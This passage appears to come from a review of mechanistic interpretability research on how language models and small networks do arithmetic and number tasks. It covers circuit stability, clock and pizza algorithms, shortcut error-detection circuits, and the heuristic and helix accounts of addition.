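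Redundancy can explain why such a small difference in the rule matters so much. Suppose a model has three interchangeable edges and needs any two of them. Three searches might return the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. No edge appears in every pair, so a researcher who kept only the edges found in all the searches would keep none, while one who kept the edges found in most searches would keep all three.

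In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits for a band. Yet Makou and colleagues found that a circuit was about as accurate on test prompts from another sample of the same band as on its own test prompts. The first accuracy was between 99.0% and 101.7% of the second, averaged by model. Variation in a circuit's edges across bootstrap samples is therefore not enough to show that the mechanism itself is unstable.

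The shared edges also make sense as a mechanism, because they connect many heads that attend to the previous token and many induction heads, a combination that earlier research had identified as the way transformers copy sequences.

In another test, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all conditions, added the edges specific to one band and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. The second gain was 97% of the first in this model and at least 81% in the other four. However, the gains equal the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuits in all five models. The test may therefore have restored every edge outside the common core, not only those specific to one band. If so, it repeats the comparison in the table and adds no independent evidence.

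### Swapping internal states between bands

Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt from another band and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. Models with more than 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

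These interventions are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the transfer tests. They worked best late in the model, at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, as in the experiment where Naganna and colleagues copied late neurons between arithmetic formats. The result shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but two different mechanisms could produce that form.

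When Makou and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, the model reached its final answer later for rare words (78% to 90% of its depth) than for common words (61% to 72%). The cause is unclear. The study supports a shared rule and largely interchangeable connections, but not identical processing at every layer.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether a circuit seems complete depends on which connections researchers keep when they test it. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit includes only one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and feeds the other 49 components the head's output from a corrupted prompt. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50 connections, because the head is the source of at least one connection in the circuit.

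In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions gave about 12% accuracy under edge-level evaluation, but accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points. Source-level evaluation restores many connections that the discovery method had removed, so it can make an incomplete set of edges look almost perfect.

Source-level evaluation also makes cross-condition transfer less informative. It keeps every output of the heads in a circuit, so two circuits with the same heads but different edges become nearly identical. Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level evaluation for comparing circuits. A source-level test can still support the narrower claim that a set of heads and MLP blocks is enough for a task, but it can't show that the circuit's particular connections are enough.

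### A control with two different rules

A test that never finds a difference would also produce these results. To check for this, Makou and colleagues used the small transformers they had trained to copy a token or recall a memorized one, depending on a cue.

Seven of the ten trained models learned both rules. In six of these seven, removing attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and removing MLP blocks damaged recall but not copying. The search for circuits covered only these six.

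| Measure in the six models | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index between circuits | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy of a circuit on the other's prompts | Nearly unchanged | 0.577 |

The scoring compares each rule's answer with the other rule's answer, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. The Jaccard index between rules was not far above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, but this is an easy case because one rule relies on attention and the other on MLP blocks, whereas two ways of adding numbers could share most of their components.

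The transfer test also has limited power. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an own-band advantage must be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantages in the copying task were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant. These advantages disappeared when Makou and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, which the researchers take as evidence that the original type of ablation produced them. But the circuits in the three largest models barely functioned with zeros, so there was little room for any advantage to appear.

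The results might also depend on ACDC. Makou and colleagues repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, which selected substantially different edges. The own-band advantage was at most 4.6 points, and its direction varied. But EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reproduce at least half of the model's accuracy, and larger circuits are more likely to overlap in what they can do.

The coarseness of the circuits is a more serious limit for arithmetic. They consist of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, and each connection is either kept or removed at every token position. Two prompts could use different neurons in the same MLP block, and this test would not detect the difference. Prompt families pose the same problem, since a head can receive different signals for different prompts. A study of arithmetic would therefore have to repeat the transfer test with neurons or learned features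 to show that two formats use the same computation.

### Two circuits for one Boolean function

The problem also arises in small models and when the search isn't noisy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether only one explanation satisfies the usual criteria for a good explanation. If so, they call it identifiable, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

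They trained very small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. One of these functions is exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The following network, invented for illustration, computes it with four hidden units:

- Unit 1 outputs 1 if A or B is 1, or both.
- Unit 2 outputs 1 if A and B are both 1.
- Unit 3 outputs 1 if only A is 1.
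- Unit 4 outputs 1 if only B is 1.

The network answers 1 if the total, unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 + unit 4, is greater than ½:

| A | B | Unit 1 − unit 2 | Unit 3 + unit 4 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting units 3 and 4 to zero leaves every answer unchanged, and so does setting units 1 and 2 to zero instead. The circuits {1, 2} and {3, 4} are therefore both perfectly faithful, but they share no units, so their Jaccard index is 0. They also suggest different procedures. Units 1 and 2 together check for "at least one but not both", while units 3 and 4 check the two acceptable cases separately. A search that removes units one at a time would end with the pair that doesn't contain the first unit it removed.

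Méloux and colleagues searched their networks exhaustively, so they didn't rely on a discovery method that might miss a circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many circuits that compute XOR perfectly. A single circuit also had several valid interpretations, because the same activations can stand for the inputs and outputs of different logic gates.

They also tried the reverse, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly in the XOR network, and each matched several different sets of neurons. Intervening on internal states is a stricter test than comparing answers, but here it did not single out one explanation either.

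One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, only useful for the researcher's purpose. Either circuit is enough to predict the invented network's answers, but predicting what happens when units 1 and 2 fail requires knowing about units 3 and 4. Méloux and colleagues discuss this practical standard alongside stricter ones, such as requiring an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria.

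The invented network computes XOR in two ways at once, so a complete description would include both. It is harder to tell what kind of non-uniqueness occurs in a large model. For the Pythia models, Makou and colleagues have good evidence that the search is unstable and that many small sets of edges work equally well, but they leave open whether the models contain fully independent pathways. In either case, finding a faithful arithmetic circuit does not show that it is fundamental in the sense of being unique, even if it recurs on every prompt.

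### Clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition

Whether many models share a circuit is a separate question, and modular addition is the best-studied mathematical example. Modular addition works like a clock, on which three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small one-layer transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58. These networks learn only this task, so they are much simpler than language models.

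The networks place the numbers on a circle. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on a clock, the number a has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa)

(A network can also arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, which changes w.) Earlier research had found that such a network adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates to obtain the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and gives each possible answer c the score

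clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. Attention makes the multiplication possible, because it multiplies what it copies by weights that themselves depend on the input.

They then trained networks whose attention weights are constant and found what they call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Its score is

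pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, the scores for the correct answer would be:

| Sum | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre. The centre lies on every line, so the pizza algorithm can't determine their sum. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. In the network with constant attention, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

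Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of numbers that are the same distance apart, relative to its variation among all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 in the network with constant attention, as expected for the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

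The study appears to show that a correct answer isn't enough to tell which algorithm a network uses. Both networks solve the task and place numbers on circles, but one multiplies coordinates and the other averages them. The study is also evidence against a circuit being unique within its network, because several imperfect copies of one algorithm can run side by side.

### The argument for a shared geometry

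Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks actually use the same algorithm. They group all the neurons that respond at one frequency, meaning one ordering of the numbers around the circle, and study the group as a whole. Before the nonlinear function, the value of a typical first-layer neuron is approximately

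cos(wa + s) + cos(wb + t)

where s and t are shifts that the neuron has learned. If s equals t in every neuron, the group depends only on the sums

(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb)

These are twice the coordinates of the midpoint, and the possible points fill a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the group preserves both original points, and the possible values form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. Adding the coordinates of the two points turns the torus into the disc. A neuron of this kind can't represent the clock algorithm's cos(w(a + b)), because that requires multiplication.

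To see which shapes occur, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two kinds of transformer. A neuron with equal shifts responds most strongly when a equals b, and most neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked at or near pairs where this holds. A network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of the clock algorithm also had a disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in the neuron group. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

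Their results are strong evidence that the first layers are more alike than the two names suggest, but they don't show that the networks are the same. Some neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention also contain a term that depends directly on a + b, as the clock algorithm would require. The two designs still differed strongly on a measure introduced by Zhong and colleagues, which compares how the output responds to small changes in each number. A shared first-layer shape also doesn't explain why, when Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle, accuracy depended on the distance between the numbers in one of their networks but not in the other.

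The disagreement is partly about how abstractly to describe an algorithm. An earlier paper by the same group, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that clock and pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several remainders can together determine a number. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 9 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, the networks can't use exact remainders, but each group of neurons can favour answers that are roughly evenly spaced, such as every fourth number. Combining several groups leaves one answer that they all favour.

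On this description, all these networks share a mechanism for modular addition. A description that includes how each group combines its two inputs may still distinguish between the networks. Anyone who claims that an arithmetic circuit is fundamental because many models share it therefore has to specify whether they share particular operations, the shape of a representation or only a general strategy. The evidence from modular addition also comes from networks trained only on that task, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended their method to other tasks.

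### Number comparison in six language models

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared pretrained language models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Six models from three families chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98% of the time. To find the responsible attention heads, the researchers swapped the two numbers to create the corrupted prompt, then copied each head's output at the last token from the clean run. The table gives the share of the original preference that the two most influential heads restored separately:

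| Model | Layer of strongest head | Strongest head | Second strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 33% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 22% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 25 of 42 | 8% | 7% |

In the Qwen models, one or two heads about two thirds of the way through the model seem to produce the signal for "greater than". When the researchers plotted activations along their two directions of greatest variation, the outputs of these heads separated prompts with the answer "Yes" from those with the answer "No", but the residual stream entering the same layer did not. Adding more or less of the signal to a head's output steadily shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" and often changed the model's answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads ranked highest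 for numbers of two, four and eight digits.

Llama and Gemma differed in that the two answers were already separate in the residual stream before the layer of the strongest head. The separation appeared from layer 13 in Llama and partly from about layer 18 in Gemma. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many components and that their strongest heads mainly amplify an existing signal.

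The patching scores support this conclusion better for Gemma than for Llama. Llama's strongest head restored slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's and stood out more from the next head. The case for a different mechanism in Llama therefore depends mostly on where the two answers first separate. That is uncertain because the plot shows only two directions, and a Qwen model might represent the answer before its strongest heads in a form the plot doesn't show.

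Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may contain a comparison circuit that their methods couldn't isolate. The results still count against treating the Qwen heads as a universal circuit, but they don't show that the other models compare numbers by a different procedure. In all six models, patching the position of the first digit of either number changed the preference, as any sensible method of comparison would require. Pairs such as 1923 and 1987, which share their first two digits, would test this better. If patching the third digit reverses the answer and patching the fourth does not, and this holds in every model, then the models follow the same rule for finding the digit that matters, even if they apply it with different heads.

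## Consistent circuits that implement shortcuts

A circuit can affect the answer and recur in every template without doing what its name suggests. The clearest example comes from checking arithmetic. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that small language models use to detect errors in a worked solution, and found one that mostly compares two numbers in the text.

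### One error-detection circuit for eight templates

Each prompt asks whether a piece of reasoning contains mistakes, presents a word problem with a worked solution, and ends with "The above reasoning is". The model should continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The problems add two single-digit numbers whose sum has two digits. The error is either in the result of the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples").

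Bertolazzi and colleagues wrote eight templates with different sentence structures and lengths, and varied the names, objects, verbs and instructions within each. They generated 6,000 pairs of prompts for each template and type of error. The clean prompt in each pair contains the error, because they were studying how models detect it, and the corrupted prompt does not. They tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

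They searched for a circuit in each template separately. Attribution patching on 5,000 pairs ranked the edges, and the other 1,000 pairs determined how many of the top edges were needed to reproduce 99% to 101% of the model's preference for one verdict over the other. They then combined the eight circuits into a soft intersection circuit. For each edge e, they calculated

f(e) = (number of template circuits that contain e) / 8

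and kept the edges for which f(e) was at least a threshold τ. An edge that occurs in six of the eight circuits has a value of 0.75, so it stays in the circuit when τ is 5/8 and drops out when τ is 7/8. A threshold of 1/8 keeps every edge that occurs in any of the circuits, and a threshold of 8/8 keeps only those that occur in all of them.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the template circuits for errors in the final answer had between 101 and 208 edges. Only 53 edges were in all eight circuits, but these alone gave near-perfect faithfulness across the templates, unlike the edges common to all conditions in Makou and colleagues' copying task. For errors in the result of the equation, τ = 5/8 gave the best balance between size and faithfulness. It kept 245 edges, including 49 of the 53.

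### Heads that compare two numbers

Many of the edges in these circuits involve attention heads in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. One such head, in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attends strongly from a digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the equation's result when the two digits match. If the equation gives 13 and the final answer is 16, attention is high between the first digits, which are both 1, and low between the second digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues call such heads consistency heads and found them in all four models. They also found heads that attend strongly when the numbers differ.

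A model that relies on these heads should fail on a solution such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The sum is wrong, but the two numbers agree. The layer-12 head attends to both pairs of digits here, as it does when the solution is correct. The models' verdicts follow the same pattern:

| Model | Error only in the result | Error only in the final answer | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|---|
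| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

These percentages are the share of pairs in which the model judged both the faulty and the valid solution correctly. A model that called every solution valid would score 0%, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%. The model with extra mathematical training was the best at detecting single errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones.

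When Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the prompts off after the equals sign, all four models gave the correct result every time. The circuits that calculate this result are mostly in higher layers, while the consistency heads are in lower and middle ones. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could decode the correct result only from the higher layers, so the comparison seems to happen before the correct result is available. Phi-3-Mini is consistent with this explanation. A probe could partly decode the result from its middle layers, and it detected more repeated errors than the other models.

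The researchers tested the explanation with two interventions. In the first, they ran each model on a solution with the same error in both places, but gave a few consistency heads the attention patterns they have when only the equation is wrong. Error detection improved considerably in all four models. However, they also multiplied these patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, whereas attention weights from one position normally add up to 1. The experiment therefore shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not that they have this much influence at their normal strength.

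The second intervention took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's internal state from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's result, where the model has worked out what the next digit should be, and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. This raised accuracy on repeated errors by around 81 points. Accuracy hardly fell on errors in the equation alone. It should have fallen if the added state helped only by making the result look different from the final answer, because in those cases the state would match the correct final answer. The model therefore seems able to use the correct result for checking if it receives that result early enough. The same intervention helped Llama-3.2-3B much less.

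### Varying the wording and varying the error

The eight templates could not reveal the shortcut, because comparing the two numbers gives the right verdict on every solution used in the search:

| Solution | Correct verdict | Verdict from comparing the numbers | Used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples | Valid | Valid | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
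| 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | Invalid | Invalid | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples | Invalid | Valid | No |

Eighty templates would have had the same problem. The researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the error so that two properties that had always occurred together no longer did. To choose such a change, a researcher has to think of a simpler rule that would give the same answers, then find inputs on which that rule fails.

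Common practices can hide these inputs even when a researcher includes them. Bertolazzi and colleagues searched only on pairs that the model judged correctly. Had they included repeated errors, this filter would have removed about 88% of those pairs for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The pairing of prompts also matters because, in every pair they used, the numbers agree in one prompt and disagree in the other, so patching assigns high scores to units that detect agreement. Pairing "5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples" with "5 + 8 = 13, so 13 apples" would keep the numbers in agreement and change only whether the sum is correct.

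The full models make the mistakes that the circuit predicts, so the circuit is not an artifact of the search. The label "error detection" is misleading because it describes the task the researchers set, not the rule the models follow. The study covers only small models and sums of single-digit numbers, so larger models may well check their sums properly.

### A bag of heuristics for calculation

Calculation itself may also consist of simple rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) bases its "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic on an analysis of single neurons in Llama-3-8B, with further tests on Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. For each of the four basic operators, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama-3-8B's performance.

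To find out what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues recorded each one's activation at the last token for every pair of numbers. They then compared the activations with several kinds of rule:

- An operand or the result lies in a certain range, such as 150 to 180.
- An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- An operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
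- The two operands are equal.
- The result is one of a few unrelated numbers (for division only).

Suppose 9,000 problems satisfy a rule. The researchers take the 9,000 problems on which a neuron is most active, and assign the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of those problems satisfy it. For rules about the result, they first multiply the activation by how much the neuron's output favours the correct answer. They can assign several rules to one neuron.

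This procedure labelled 91% of the important neurons, but some labels are stronger evidence than others. Half of all problems have an even first number, so a neuron that fired at random would reach about 50% on that rule, close to the 60% threshold. The threshold is much harder to reach by chance for a rule that only 1% of problems satisfy.

Two knockout tests support the labels. In one, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with a given label to zero. Accuracy on problems that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the other, they chose neurons for each problem according to the rules it satisfies. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the chosen neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage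 of training they tested.

The study also examined why the method sometimes fails. Slightly more neurons had applicable rules on problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong than on problems it got right, but together those neurons gave the correct answer somewhat less support. The number of relevant neurons therefore doesn't indicate whether the model will succeed.

### One sum and four neurons

The study describes four addition neurons from Llama-3-8B in detail. The sum 97 + 167 = 264 satisfies at least one rule for each of them, while 131 + 118 = 249 satisfies a rule for only one:

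| Neuron | Rules | 97 + 167 = 264 | 131 + 118 = 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, neuron 10226 | First number at most 50 or at most 100; second number at most 100 | Yes, first number is 97 | No |
| Layer 17, neuron 1463 | First or second number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Yes, both do | No |
| Layer 31, neuron 2919 | Result has 6 in the tens place, or ends in 64 | Yes, both | No |
| Layer 31, neuron 9208 | Result is 240 to 270 or 250 to 300, or has 5 in the tens place | Yes, both ranges | Yes, 240 to 270 |

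The two neurons in layer 31 directly affect the answer. Neuron 9208 most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, and neuron 2919 promotes numbers such as 164, 163 and 464. The neurons in layers 16 and 17 respond to the operands, and their outputs promote numbers with no clear relation to the sum. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information to later layers.

No single neuron has to identify 264. In the following example, with invented values, one neuron adds 2 to the score of every number from 250 to 270, another adds 2 to numbers that end in 63 or 64, and a third adds 1 to even numbers:

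| Possible answer | From 250 to 270 | Ends in 63 or 64 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 263 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 254 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 164 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The correct answer, 264, gets the most support, although each rule also supports wrong answers. Without the first neuron, 264 would tie with 164, and without the third it would tie with 263. In a real model, other neurons with overlapping rules could break such ties, which is one reason removing all the neurons for one rule leaves many answers unchanged.

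A set of such neurons can be stable even if most of its members are irrelevant to most sums. A neuron that matters for a tenth of all sums will affect about ten problems in any sample of 100. If its effect on those ten is large, its average effect will be high enough to include it in the circuit for each sample. The list of neurons then looks consistent, even though different neurons on it affect the answers to different problems.

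This would explain why Li and Subramani found that circuits for individual addition problems have so few neurons in common. A neuron that contributes to a tenth of the sums would recur too rarely to enter their consensus circuit. This is an inference, and noise in the scores for single prompts could also produce low reuse. If the inference is right, repeating their analysis on sums that satisfy the same rule, such as those with results from 240 to 270, should show higher reuse.

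The rules also seem to hold across formats, since Naganna and colleagues found that shared neurons keep related labels in symbols, word problems and code. But a label does not explain how a neuron comes to follow its rule. Neuron 9208 can respond to results from 240 to 270 only if it receives information about the sum, which the model has usually computed by layer 31. Removing such neurons would ruin the answer even if earlier layers had calculated it by a general method.

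### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose such a method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models' internal state for a number a is approximately

state = a × v + sum over T of [ cos(2πa/T) × p + sin(2πa/T) × q ]

where T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, v is a fixed vector, and p and q are fixed vectors for each T. Each pair of cosine and sine terms places the number on a circle that it goes around once every T steps. Together with the straight line given by v, a circle forms a helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for the combination of all four circles and the line.

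On this account, the models add by combining rotations, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. For 58 + 67, the rotations in full turns are:

| Period T | 58 | 67 | Combined rotation | Information about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1, same as 0 | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5, same as 0.5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 1.25, same as 0.25 | Ends in 25 |

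The line separates 125 from 25, which have the same position on every circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced the state for the first number with the fitted helix for a different number and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the other number's real state. A general-purpose compression of the state to nine dimensions, the same number as the helix, gave 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result is not just due to the formula's flexibility.

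They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into an answer. The main gap in this account is the step in the middle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as

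cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

but they could not isolate this computation in the model.

The helix also fits less well outside addition. For multiplying by 1.5 and for integer division by 5, it did worse than the nine-dimensional compression, which suggests that number representations contain other structure too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses modified methods, and say the clock algorithm may be only one of several that a model combines.

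### Whether both accounts can hold

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because the helix describes the signals that neurons receive and the rules describe when the neurons are active. A neuron whose input follows a cosine with period 5 in the first number will, like neuron 1463, be most active when that number leaves a particular remainder. One whose input has period 10 in the sum will be most active for sums with a particular last digit. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons with the linear and periodic terms of the helix. With the modelled inputs, these neurons achieved about 75% of their performance with real inputs.

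The accounts conflict over whether the model builds one representation of the sum that works for all the numbers it can handle. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that it does and that later layers read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues argue that many separate rules contribute to the answer without a single coherent procedure. The knockouts show that neurons matter for the problems their rules describe, and the helix experiments show that the model uses a compact code for numbers. Neither study shows how the model gets from two operands to a sum.

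The two studies also tested the same models on different problems. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right in the helix study, which used numbers up to 99 and the instruction "Output ONLY a number". It got only 23% right in the other study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instruction. Both teams kept only correct answers for most of their analyses, so even their results for GPT-J describe different sets of problems.

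GPT-J's errors are consistent with both accounts. About 74% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or too low. Failure to carry does not seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the final conversion, in which numbers 10 apart receive similar support. But a bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its rules for the last digit were more reliable than its rules for ranges.

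Numbers a hundred apart would be more informative, because 2, 5, 10 and 100 all divide 100. The sums 124 + 31 and 224 + 31 have identical rotations on all four circles, although they lie in different ranges. The sum 127 + 33 is close to the first in size but has different remainders. Researchers could remove the middle-layer neurons that matter most for 124 + 31 and check the last two digits of the other two answers. The removal should damage the answer to 224 + 31 more if the model mainly combines rotations, and the answer to 127 + 33 more if it mainly uses rules about ranges.

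Both test sums use a first number above 100 because GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. The test would not rule out a bag consisting mostly of rules about digits and remainders, since those rules also apply to numbers a hundred apart. To distinguish such a bag from the clock algorithm, researchers would still have to find out how the middle layers combine the two numbers.
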